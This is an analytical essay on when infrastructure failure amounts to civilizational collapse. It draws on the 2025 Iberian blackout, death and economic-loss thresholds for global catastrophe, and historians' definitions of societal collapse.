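# When Infrastructure Disruption Becomes Civilizational Collapse

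## What counts as an infrastructure failure, and what recovery means

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that provide the services a population needs to live and work, such as electricity, water, communications, fuel, transport and payments. These systems break down somewhere every day, and crews usually repair them within hours. Occasionally a breakdown affects a whole country. Civilizational collapse is a far larger event, a pervasive and hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to meet basic needs. Engineers, historians and researchers of global catastrophe have all written about whether an infrastructure breakdown could cause such a collapse, mostly using different terms.

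Official definitions of infrastructure failure start with physical assets. *Critical Infrastructure Failure*, a reference entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, uses the UN's definition, a failure in one or more of the structures, facilities, networks and other assets that provide services essential to the social and economic functioning of a community. European Union law also lists sectors, including energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration and space.

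People depend directly on the services, though, and only indirectly on the hardware. Little (2002), in *Controlling Cascading Failure*, called the link between systems and services critical to any discussion of infrastructure, because governments, businesses and the public need services to continue. A burst water main is an infrastructure failure, but a town with enough tanker lorries still has water. Taps can also run dry when the pipes are sound, if the pumps have no electricity.

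### Dependence and cascades

The pumps are an example of dependence between sectors, because the water company cannot supply water unless the power company supplies electricity. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, set out a standard framework for such relations and reserved the word "interdependence" for sectors that need each other. The dependence can be physical, as with the pumps, or it can be for data, as when operators cannot monitor substations without a working phone network. It can also be geographic, as when a power cable and a telephone line cross the same bridge and one flood can cut both. Logical dependencies run through rules, prices and human decisions, and most analyses give these the least attention, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at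 George Mason University.

A cascade is a failure in one component or sector that causes failures in others. Electricity is the usual concern because nearly every other sector depends on it, and it depends on some of them in turn. The US National Governors Association pointed out in *Preparing States for Extreme Electrical Power Grid Outages* that water, transport, finance and communications can fail when the grid does, and that the electricity sector relies on water, transport and telecommunications. A long outage could therefore weaken the services needed to restore power.

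Cascades in recorded incidents are usually limited. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) used a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents reported by news media around the world. In the European cases, it found that fewer sectors drove cascades than many models assume, and that hardly any reported cascades involved mutual dependence. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), which also used news reports, concluded that cascades are not rare, that they follow a small number of one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications, and that most of them stopped quickly. These findings are good evidence about ordinary failures but much weaker evidence about an outage that lasts for weeks across a large region. News archives hold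 very few such outages, and they are the cases in which mutual dependence would have time to cause damage.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down in a cascade that spread fast and that crews quickly reversed. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

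The problem was excess voltage. Power stations help to keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a station disconnects, it stops doing this. Voltage in Spain was already rising when a transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on the report. The loss pushed voltage higher. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of the European grid, and within seconds it had lost its connections to France and Morocco. Automatic load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal activated as intended but made no difference,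 because they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, not an excess of voltage. The panel attributed the blackout to several weaknesses acting together rather than to a single cause.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. The rest of the continent kept its power, apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of southern France.

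The power failure also disabled trains, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, reported that data centres kept running on batteries and diesel generators, but that traffic at four major internet exchanges (the sites where networks hand data to one another) fell by 33 to 70 percent and the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. They also noted that the industry standard is for data centres to store 12 hours of fuel, so a Spanish site that held only the minimum and received no delivery would have lost power four hours before the grid came back.

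The same researchers simulated grid failures across most of Europe and measured how much of the internet's exchange capacity would lose power. Knocking out the 5 percent of substations most central to the grid directly cut off 0.1 percent of the exchange sites. As the failure spread and the grid broke into separate islands, the figure rose to between 9 and 52 percent, depending on which islands the researchers assumed could keep themselves running.

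Restoration had setbacks. Operators tried to rebuild the Spanish grid from several starting points at once, partly by black start (starting power stations without current from outside) and partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, which operators had to restore from neighbouring zones. Voice communications broke down at some generators and local distribution companies. Even so, Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m. The panel attributed this to thorough restoration procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*.

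### Breadth, duration, restart capacity and irreversibility

Breadth is how much fails at once, measured by the number of places, services and people affected. The Iberian blackout was, by all three measures, about as broad as any European power failure in two decades.

Duration is how long essential services stay below the level the population needs. The blackout was short enough that most people got through it on the food in their cupboards, the water in the pipes and the charge in their phones.

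Restart capacity means the equipment, supplies, skills and organisation needed to bring failed services back from a standstill. Spain and Portugal had this capacity when they lost power, apart from some local gaps that they filled with help from neighbouring grids. Most of the generators had tripped on protective settings, which prevent damage, so operators were reconnecting working machines. If the same 50 million people had lost power because several hundred large transformers had burned out, they would have noticed little difference on the first evening but a great deal over the following months.

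Irreversibility is how hard it is for the people who suffered a loss, or those who come after them, to repair it. The blackout caused almost no irreversible loss to society as a whole. By the next afternoon, the electricity system was working as it had before the blackout.

Official tests of how serious a disruption is tend to focus on its breadth and duration. EU law, as UNDRR summarises it, requires governments to consider the number of users, the other sectors that depend on the service, the degree and duration of the effects, the provider's market share and the area affected, with some allowance for remote or isolated places. These criteria are sensible for deciding which companies need supervision, but none directly measures whether anyone could restart the service, so two failures with identical scores could end very differently.

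### Harm, state and reversibility

Discussions of large failures often conflate how much harm a failure does, what state it leaves a society in, and whether anyone can reverse that state. A failure can be severe in one of these respects and not in another.

One way to judge an infrastructure failure is by the harm it causes. Officials in Spain and Portugal attributed eight deaths to the 2025 blackout, half of them to carbon monoxide or fires of the kind that improvised heat, light or power can cause. The true toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared the deaths that occurred that week with a model of how many would have occurred without the blackout. For Spain, it estimated 167 extra deaths on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range from 28 to 300, mostly among women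 over 84. It found no clear excess in Portugal, and none in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Texas fared worse in February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of people without electricity, heat and water for several days and at least 246 died.

Both events did serious harm, probably more in Texas, but each place remained a functioning society with a damaged or idle power system. Hospitals, waterworks, courts and employers existed throughout and went back to work. A pandemic can kill millions of people and still leave those institutions in place. In principle, a society can also disappear with few deaths, if a region loses its power, water and employment, its people move away, and it can no longer support a population.

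Even a terrible state can be temporary, so reversibility has to be judged separately from severity. On the tenth day of an outage, a city where nothing works may look the same whether or not its services will ever return. The difference is whether crews, spare parts and fuel are on their way, which a description of conditions in the streets does not include. This is one reason vivid accounts of a long blackout are weaker evidence of permanent collapse than they seem.

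### Two senses of recovery

The date of a society's recovery depends on what one measures. Spain's transmission grid was complete again at about 4 a.m. on 29 April. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that customers were drawing 99 percent of their normal demand by 7 a.m. and all of it by 11. What "recovered" means is even more ambiguous than the date.

Recovery can mean that the old arrangement returns, with the same grid, suppliers and level of service, or, more broadly, that people can meet their needs again, even if by other means. The EU's rules for operators of critical infrastructure are closer to the broader sense, since they call for operators to identify alternative supply chains so that the essential service can resume. The UN's definition of reconstruction falls between the two, because it covers restoring infrastructure, services and livelihoods and also building them back better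 than they were. ENTSO-E's panel also recommended changing the old arrangement, so that generators in future adjust their reactive power to the voltage on the grid. Many Spanish wind and solar plants had no obligation to do this on the day of the blackout.

The choice between the two meanings of recovery hardly matters for a 16-hour outage, but it matters a great deal for a long one. Suppose a region loses its central grid for good, and ten years later its people have safe wells, local solar power, enough food and working clinics, but fewer factories and much less electricity. The region never recovered if recovery means restoring the old system, but it did, at a lower standard of living, if recovery means meeting basic needs again. Since collapse is a loss of the capacity to meet basic needs, we have to use the second meaning to judge whether a collapse has ended, or whether there was one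 at all. Permanently losing a particular technology is not enough to count as collapse. Restoring power to every line into a city is not enough to count as recovery either, if the city no longer has the staff to run its hospitals and waterworks.

### Why the line matters

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that one or two major power failures a year hit a large region or an entire country somewhere in the world. These outages do not show that civilizational collapse is possible. That would take separate evidence for each of four further claims: that services could stay down after stored supplies had run out, that the people and equipment for a restart would be missing, that nobody outside could help, and that the population would find no other way to live. A second-by-second account of a cascade provides none of this evidence.

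Spain and Portugal recovered within a day, but their own equipment still worked and the grids in France and Morocco were still running. Their recovery is weak evidence that a region could recover from a failure in which neither condition held.

The preparations also differ. After the Iberian blackout, the panel asked for automatic voltage control, checks on protective settings, realistic black-start tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks. These measures prevent or shorten outages of hours or days. A catastrophic outage, which exceeds the help neighbouring regions can give and lasts weeks to months or longer, requires different preparations. The National Governors Association found that many emergency plans assume electricity will be available after the event, and warned that shared resources run short when the affected area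 is large. Preparing for collapse would mean planning for water, food and medical care on the assumption that the old systems will not return soon. A government that mistakes one of these problems for another may spend money on measures that do little for the one it faces.

A definition of when an infrastructure failure counts as civilizational collapse must specify how widespread the failure must be, how long it must last, how much of the capacity to restart must be gone, and how permanent the loss must be. It must also specify whether any one of these conditions is enough or whether some combination is required. The definition determines what has to be proved in arguments about AI in infrastructure, because showing that AI could cause a dangerous blackout requires different evidence from showing that it could cause a collapse.

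## Global catastrophe defined by deaths and economic loss

The simplest way to define how severe an event must be is to set a threshold for deaths or economic loss. Several researchers have done this, but mostly for global catastrophe, which means serious harm to human well-being on a world scale, whether or not civilization collapses. Even a threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths does not define collapse, because an event can pass it while civilization keeps working, and a collapse can begin long before deaths reach it.

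The field has no agreed numerical threshold for a global catastrophe. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, started from 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and reported that definitions vary. The common ones refer to the death of a significant fraction of humanity or a significant loss of well-being worldwide, but authors differ on how much is significant.

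### Thresholds from 10 million deaths to 2 billion

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) made the term "global catastrophic risk" well known with their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but said in the introduction that it lacked a sharp definition. They would not count a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They would count one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escaped unharmed. They saw no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two.

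Later accounts have simplified this definition in different ways. Baum's 2009 review of the book gives it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages "or more", which turns the upper reference point into a minimum. Other summaries give the whole range from 10,000 to 10 million deaths as the threshold, sometimes with dollar figures ten times too low. The original text supports neither reading. Ten million deaths are enough, but a disaster that killed 3 million people might also count.

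Bostrom and Cirkovic also used the word "global" loosely. Their list of past global catastrophes includes the An Shi Rebellion, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, although nearly all the deaths in these events occurred in China. By that standard, a power failure confined to one very large country could be a global catastrophe if enough people died. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* uses the term more narrowly, for harm across several continents.

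*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), published by the same foundation, set a much higher threshold of deaths of about a tenth of the world's population. Its definition, which ScienceAlert quotes, also includes events that would "have a comparable impact", so a disaster with fewer deaths could qualify if someone judged it equally bad. Atkinson (1999) set the threshold at a quarter of the population, as have some researchers of asteroid and comet impacts.

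Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defined a slightly different concept, "civilizational devastation", as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world output lasting more than a decade. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless governments acquire far greater powers to police individuals or to coordinate globally. He needed a threshold for how much destruction would justify those powers despite their drawbacks. He set it well below human extinction, reasoning that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

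Both figures are beyond modern experience. Bostrom noted that 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza as a share of population. World output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. But Bostrom chose the figures to mark the point at which drastic prevention is justified, which may not be the point at which a society loses the ability to repair itself.

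| Definition | Deaths | Deaths in a population of 8 billion | Economic loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, too small to qualify | 10,000 | 10,000 (about 0.0001%) | $10 billion | None |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, large enough to qualify | 10 million | 10 million (about 0.1%) | $10 trillion | None |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10% | 800 million | No figure, but a "comparable impact" counts | None |
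| Bostrom, "civilizational devastation" | 15% | 1.2 billion | World output down by more than 50% | More than 10 years, for the economic loss only |
| Atkinson | 25% | 2 billion | No figure | None |

Atkinson's threshold is 200 times the number of deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered sufficient. The economic figures are also far apart. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so losing half of it for a decade would cost at least $500 trillion, or fifty times the 2008 figure. Fixed sums also become less meaningful over time, since $10 trillion was about a sixth of a year's world output in 2008 but is less than a tenth today.

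Only Bostrom's 2019 definition includes a duration, and he applied it only to economic output. The death thresholds could be met by a week of killing or by thirty years of slow decline. In a slow decline, it is also hard to say which deaths the event caused. About 60 million people die every year, so ordinary deaths add up to a tenth of today's population in 13 or 14 years. The thresholds therefore make sense only if they refer to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Researchers can estimate that number fairly well for a pandemic or a short blackout. It would be much harder for a decade of bad water and understaffed hospitals, because they would have to guess how many people would have died in that decade without the disruption.

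### Definitions without numbers

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title (2022), defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and gives no figures. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), described risks that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization, but the enacted definition omits "destroy". The omission may make little practical difference, since anything that destroyed civilization would also harm it, but it leaves the Act with no separate category for collapse. Congress reserved "existential risk" for human extinction, so a permanent collapse with survivors would be in the same legal category as a severe pandemic.

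Congress included infrastructure in its definition of a related term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers threats that may be severe enough to cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilization. Because of the "or", infrastructure failure is enough by itself, and the definition sets no conditions on how many countries lose service, for how long, or whether anyone can restore it. Read literally, it might cover anything that could cause another Iberian blackout. The examples that follow include nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, so Congress evidently had larger events in mind.

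The Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident", which it uses for national disasters, comes closer to describing a long outage. It may include an incident with a sustained national impact over a prolonged period, or one that could quickly exceed the resources of state and local governments and private companies in the affected area. Neither feature appears in the definition of global catastrophic risk. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research organisation RAND, uses the Act's global wording to assess six threats. Anyone who applies that wording has to decide what "significantly" means, and careful analysts could disagree.

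Seth Baum, a researcher of global catastrophic risk, and several co-authors based their definitions on the condition of civilization. In *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, Baum and Handoh (2014) drew on the work of environmental scientists who study planetary boundaries. These scientists look for thresholds beyond which the Earth's natural systems would shift into a fundamentally different state, and they recommend staying a safe distance away. Baum and Handoh proposed a similar boundary for human systems and defined a global catastrophe as the crossing of a large and damaging threshold in the human system. Since nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, they recommended estimating and reducing the probability of crossing it.

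Baum (2018), in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, explained the definition in terms of resilience, a system's capacity to withstand disturbances while remaining in the same general state. An event is a global catastrophe if it exceeds the resilience of global civilization. Later summaries credit Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, with the same definition. Maher and Baum focused mostly on the aftermath, when survivors might live in small, isolated communities without global trade. They also applied the idea of resilience to these survivors, and sketched paths on which humanity dies out, continues in smaller numbers or recovers its former state.

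This definition is much closer to the idea of collapse than a death toll is, because it depends on whether civilization keeps working. But it is hard to apply. Baum acknowledged that historical data cannot directly provide the probability or severity of a global catastrophe, and that it is difficult to say how severe an event civilization could endure. Baum and Handoh reasonably called their definition theoretically precise, but it gives analysts little help in judging whether a particular disaster would cross the threshold. "The same general state" is also open to interpretation, since a society can change a great deal and still meet its people's basic needs.

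### The Black Death, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19

Pandemics are useful tests of these thresholds because they have killed people on that scale. The Black Death of 1346 to 1353 is the largest on record. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), a research note on the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives a best estimate that it killed 10 percent of everyone alive at the time, or 44 percent using the highest available death toll. A HuffPost article about Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' report put the toll nearer one person in six.

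Which thresholds the Black Death passed depends on which of these estimates is right. At 10 percent, it only just meets Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' standard and falls short of the other population-share thresholds. At one in six, it also counts as civilizational devastation under Bostrom's definition, and at 44 percent it passes Atkinson's threshold too. This uncertainty is a particular problem because the Black Death is the most severe case available for testing the thresholds.

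Europe suffered some of the worst losses, but its kingdoms, courts, church and markets survived. England and France were at war before the plague arrived and again within a decade. Historians' reconstructions suggest that total output in England fell by less than the population did, since the survivors produced more per person, and labourers' wages rose. Families and whole villages disappeared, but the wider society could still meet basic needs. It is debatable whether it remained in "the same general state", because the shortage of workers helped to weaken serfdom in western Europe, which a historian could reasonably call a fundamental change.

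The 1918 influenza was smaller. *What We Owe the Future*'s best estimate is that it killed 0.9 percent of the world's population, with 10 percent as the highest estimate, and HuffPost reports as many as 5 percent. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that it killed about 2 percent and reduced output per person by about 6 percent in the typical country. Bostrom and Cirkovic listed this pandemic as a global catastrophe, but its deaths reach a tenth of the population only on the highest estimate, and a 6 percent loss of output is far below half. Governments fighting a world war when the pandemic began were able to negotiate a peace while it was still spreading.

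COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 standard, in both deaths and economic loss, but not by any of the later standards. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population and less than a fiftieth of the number that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' standard requires. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. In early 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that output through 2024 would be nearly $14 trillion lower in total than it had forecast before the pandemic. Power grids and water systems kept running almost everywhere during the pandemic.

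All three pandemics passed at least one threshold without causing a general collapse. This is good evidence that mass death does not automatically destroy a society's ability to function. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure failure, because disease leaves pipes, power stations and warehouses intact for the survivors. When water or power fails, people lose the service first, and most of the deaths come later if nobody restores it.

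### Why researchers still want a number

Bostrom and Cirkovic argued for treating very different disasters as one field because attention is scarce and prevention is expensive, so governments have to compare risks. People who study each danger separately may fixate on the one or two that have caught the public imagination. Deaths are a crude common unit for comparing risks, but epidemiologists, nuclear strategists and grid engineers can all use them. Legislators have also used deaths and dollar damage in AI laws.

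Numbers also make it possible to check forecasts. Two people who disagree about whether a pandemic will kill 10 percent of humanity this century agree on what would prove one of them wrong, but they could argue indefinitely about whether a pandemic had exceeded civilization's resilience. For asteroids, researchers can estimate how large an impact would have to be to kill a given share of humanity and how often objects of that size hit the Earth. It is hard to act on a very small probability without some idea of the harm involved. Baum recalled that the US Congress and NASA set up a survey for large asteroids and comets in the 1990s even though the annual probability of a collision was only about one in 500,000.

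By a rough calculation, a blackout could affect the whole world and, if it ended within a day, fall well short of the 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered sufficient for a global catastrophe. The 2025 blackout caused an estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain, or about 3.5 per million people. At that rate, a worldwide blackout of the same length would kill about 28,000 people. The real toll might be several times higher, because Spain is rich and the weather was mild, but it would still be far below 10 million. World output is about $300 billion a day, so a full day without any production would cost about 3 percent of $10 trillion. Losses would take about a month to reach $10 trillion, even if all production stopped.

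### What the totals leave out

The main objection is that deaths and lost output measure only harm, not the condition of the people, equipment and institutions needed for repairs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' threshold, applied to today's population, is 800 million deaths, slightly more than Europe's population. If one person in ten died everywhere, every electricity company and hospital in the world would lose staff, but most would probably keep operating with difficulty. If instead everyone in Europe died and nobody elsewhere did, the death toll would be nearly the same and a whole civilization would be gone, but the rest of the world would have its workforce intact.

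The location of the damage matters because, as Baum pointed out, a regional catastrophe leaves other regions intact and able to help with recovery. He described the conditions for a global failure with no recovery as an important open question. A death threshold does not answer this question, because the same death toll could be followed by recovery or by no recovery.

The totals also lag behind the damage. Baum cited an estimate that existing food stocks could support the world's population for four to seven months. Suppose farming failed worldwide and could not restart for years. If governments shared the stocks evenly, most people could still be alive after three months, and the death toll might be below every threshold in the table, even though humanity had already lost most of its ability to feed itself. In practice, governments would not share evenly and people would begin to die sooner,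 but the loss of capacity would still come before most of the deaths.

Bostrom's economic test takes even longer to apply. If world output fell by 60 percent and stayed there, nobody could confirm that the event met his definition until more than ten years had passed. The delay doesn't matter for his purpose, which was to compare possible futures in advance, but an official in the second year of a crisis could not use the definition to decide whether to plan for recovery or for a permanently poorer society.

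Counting also depends on institutions that a collapse would damage. The World Health Organization published its estimate of the COVID-19 death toll in May 2022, more than two years into the pandemic, and the figure was nearly three times the number of deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2021. Governments, laboratories and computer networks were all working, but many countries lack complete death records, so the organization's researchers had to fill the gaps with statistical models. Economic output figures need tax returns, business surveys and a currency still in use. In a collapse, registrars and statisticians might stop work early, leaving nobody to report that the threshold had been passed.

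A collapse with few deaths could qualify under either Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' or Bostrom's definition, because they include events comparable to, or at least as bad as, the stated losses. But the person applying the definition would have to judge the collapse by some other standard, such as whether food, water and power supplies and government still functioned and whether anyone could restore them, and neither definition includes one.

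## Societal collapse as historians and social scientists define it

Historians and archaeologists rarely have death registers or national accounts for the societies they study, so they define collapse by what happened to a society's institutions, economy and settlements. But they disagree about which changes count as collapse. Some look for a loss of complexity or political unity, some for a sweeping change in how people live, and some for a loss of the capacity to meet people's needs. A long power failure could do great damage by one of these measures and very little by another.

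### Loss of complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) defined collapse as a fast and substantial loss of the "sociopolitical complexity" that a society had established. Most later writers either adopt this definition or argue with it. Complexity here means how many different social roles a society has and how unequally it distributes wealth and power. A kingdom with tax collectors, priests, potters and soldiers under one ruler is more complex than a cluster of villages where nearly everyone farms.

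Tainter's definition applies only to a society that had been at its level of complexity, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore regarded the end of the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. The loss of complexity must also be substantial and take no more than a few decades; he classed anything slower or milder as decline. Signs of collapse include less specialisation of work, weaker central control, less trade, less flow of information, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government.

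Joseph Tainter explained collapse by diminishing returns. Societies add officials, rules and specialists to solve problems, but each addition brings less benefit than the last, until the whole structure uses more resources than its benefits justify. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned this idea into a simulation of 400 family lines. Whenever energy production fell below what the society needed, one labourer became an administrator, who produced nothing himself but made the labourers connected to him more productive. Early appointments raised output, but later ones lowered it, eventually to zero in the basic version. Letting family lines change roles at random could keep the society going for longer. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it is weak evidence about real societies because in the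 basic version the society could respond to a shortage only by appointing another administrator.

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond broadened the definition to a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He admitted that the threshold for "drastic" is arbitrary. In *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of collapse research, Middleton (2012) objected that a strict emphasis on population does not fit many well-known collapses. Diamond's requirement that the loss be prolonged is still useful, because Tainter's definition limits how long the fall may take but sets no minimum duration for its effects.

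### The Byzantine objection

The philosopher Daniel Steel, Belotti and colleagues have made the most detailed case against defining collapse as a loss of complexity. Their main example in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (2024) is the Byzantine Empire in the 7th century, when it lost Egypt and Syria to Arab armies. Tainter, who had defined collapse as a loss of complexity, argued in a later article that the empire avoided collapse by simplifying itself. It cut its government drastically, and its economy reorganised around self-sufficient estates. These changes look very much like collapse by Tainter's own definition. Steel and colleagues argued that if simplification can save a society, it makes little sense to define collapse as simplification.

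Tainter could reply that Byzantium did not fall far enough. His examples of dropping to a lower level of complexity include a nation-state breaking up into chiefdoms, whereas Byzantium kept its emperor, army and capital. Steel and colleagues anticipated this reply and thought it missed the point, but it is stronger than they allowed, because the extent of the cuts matters. A company can save itself by closing a few branches, but it has still failed if it closes nearly all of them. The reply's main weakness is that Tainter never explained what separates one level of complexity from the next, so nobody can check whether Byzantium dropped a whole level.

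An anonymous reviewer of Steel and colleagues' article suggested another defence, that Byzantium's simplification was not a collapse because its rulers did it on purpose. Steel and colleagues replied that Tainter's definition does not require a collapse to be unintended, and that he sometimes described collapse as a rational response to diminishing returns.

The end of the European colonial empires raises a similar difficulty. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo (2024) pointed out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that if collapse only means simpler government, their end would count as a collapse, although most people would celebrate it. Tainter had already noticed that these empires differed from most of his cases because the governments of Spain, France and Britain survived the loss of their colonies.

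### Political fragmentation and state failure

Many archaeologists identify collapse by the break-up of a state. Colin Renfrew (1979) listed the features they usually take as evidence of it: the loss of central administration, the disappearance of the traditional elite, the failure of the centralised economy, and a shift in settlement with a fall in population. In *Climate Endgame*, an article on the worst possible outcomes of climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted this approach to the present. They defined societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a relatively rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity. They treated rising death rates as a possible result of collapse, not as part of its definition.

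The archaeologist George Cowgill objected in 1988 that an empire can split into self-governing parts that are each as complex as before, without any society collapsing. Middleton noted that many scholars still call such a split a collapse. Steel and colleagues added that central control can work badly, and that some decentralisation makes a society safer. In their example, households and towns with their own solar panels and batteries depend less on a few large power stations. Kemp and colleagues could fairly reply that generating electricity locally is not state failure, and that their definition also requires lasting losses.

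State failure is a narrower event than societal collapse. The political scientists Morten Bøås and Kathleen Jennings (2007) described a failed state as one that cannot control its territory, borders and internal order, and is unable or unwilling to provide services to its citizens. Steel and colleagues pointed out that a central government is only one of the systems a society depends on. If local councils, companies, charities and trade networks can still meet most people's needs after the state fails, the society has not collapsed.

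Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* study, drew a similar distinction in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), his book on the history of collapse. He used "state collapse" for the fall of a government, "economic collapse" for events such as the Great Depression, and "population collapse" for mass death. He reserved "societal collapse" for cases in which all these structures fall apart together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

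Kemp's example of a state collapse that did not ruin its society is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991 when rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre. He reports that a decade later maternal deaths had fallen by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent from their levels under Barre. Most indicators had also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, although school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen. These figures are good evidence that people can live without a national government, and in some respects live better than under a brutal one. The evidence that losing a government is harmless is weaker, because comparing the two end points leaves out the famine of the early 1990s, which killed at least 200,000 people by most estimates. Statistics from a country without a government are also bound to be rough.

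### Transformation

The geographers Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield (2012) defined collapse as a transformation on a large social or spatial scale, with long-term effects on some combination of the environment, settlement and population, the economy, political structures, and ideology or cultural memory. Their definition does not require anyone to be worse off.

Steel and colleagues' main objection to Butzer and Endfield's definition is that it counts beneficial changes as collapse. A worldwide switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy would affect all five items in the definition. Emissions would fall, oil towns would shrink, petrol prices would no longer affect elections, and schoolchildren in 2100 might learn about the fossil fuel age as dirty and unjust. Few people would call this a collapse, and its purpose would be to prevent one. Butzer and Endfield could accept the example and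 answer that a historian's job is to describe how much changed and let readers judge whether the change was good. That answer is consistent, but it means that calling a change a collapse would not warn anyone that it was harmful.

Oran Young and Rik Leemans (2007) tried to solve the problem by adding harm to the definition. They require that the change have intolerable consequences for human welfare and that nobody can stop or control it. Steel and colleagues offered the counterexample of a world dictatorship that abolishes fossil fuels by force, which would be harmful but might prevent collapse. The example is not decisive, because the dictator would control the change, so it would not meet Young and Leemans's definition.

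### Loss of identity

Cumming and Peterson's 2017 review, *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, proposes four criteria intended to define collapse quantitatively. An event must meet all four to count as a collapse.

1. **Lost identity.** The key actors, components and interactions that made the system what it was must disappear.
2. **Speed.** The loss must be fast compared with the time the system takes to renew itself. For human systems this typically means less than 25 years, or about one generation.
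3. **Substantial loss of capital.** The system must lose a large share of what it had, such as people, wealth, infrastructure or natural resources.
4. **Lasting effects.** The consequences must persist for longer than a generation, or for much longer than the system's typical dynamics. A quick recovery means that there was no collapse.

Cumming and Peterson illustrated "substantial" loss with figures from events that other people have called collapses. Detroit's population fell by about 60 percent, from around 2 million in 1950 to around 700,000 in 2013. The Lowland Maya population of Guatemala fell by more than 90 percent between about 790 and 890. These examples fit the criterion of substantial loss much better than the criterion of speed. On a strict 25-year limit, both look like gradual decline, although individual Maya cities may have emptied much faster. A population figure is also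 of little use by itself, since many of the people who left Detroit had moved to the suburbs.

The renewable energy transition is a problem for this definition too. Steel and colleagues argued that if the world completed the switch by 2050, oil companies, refineries, pipelines and tanker fleets would disappear within about 25 years. Their owners would lose enormous sums, and the change would be extremely hard to reverse. The energy system would seem to meet all four criteria for collapse, even if everyone had more electricity than before.

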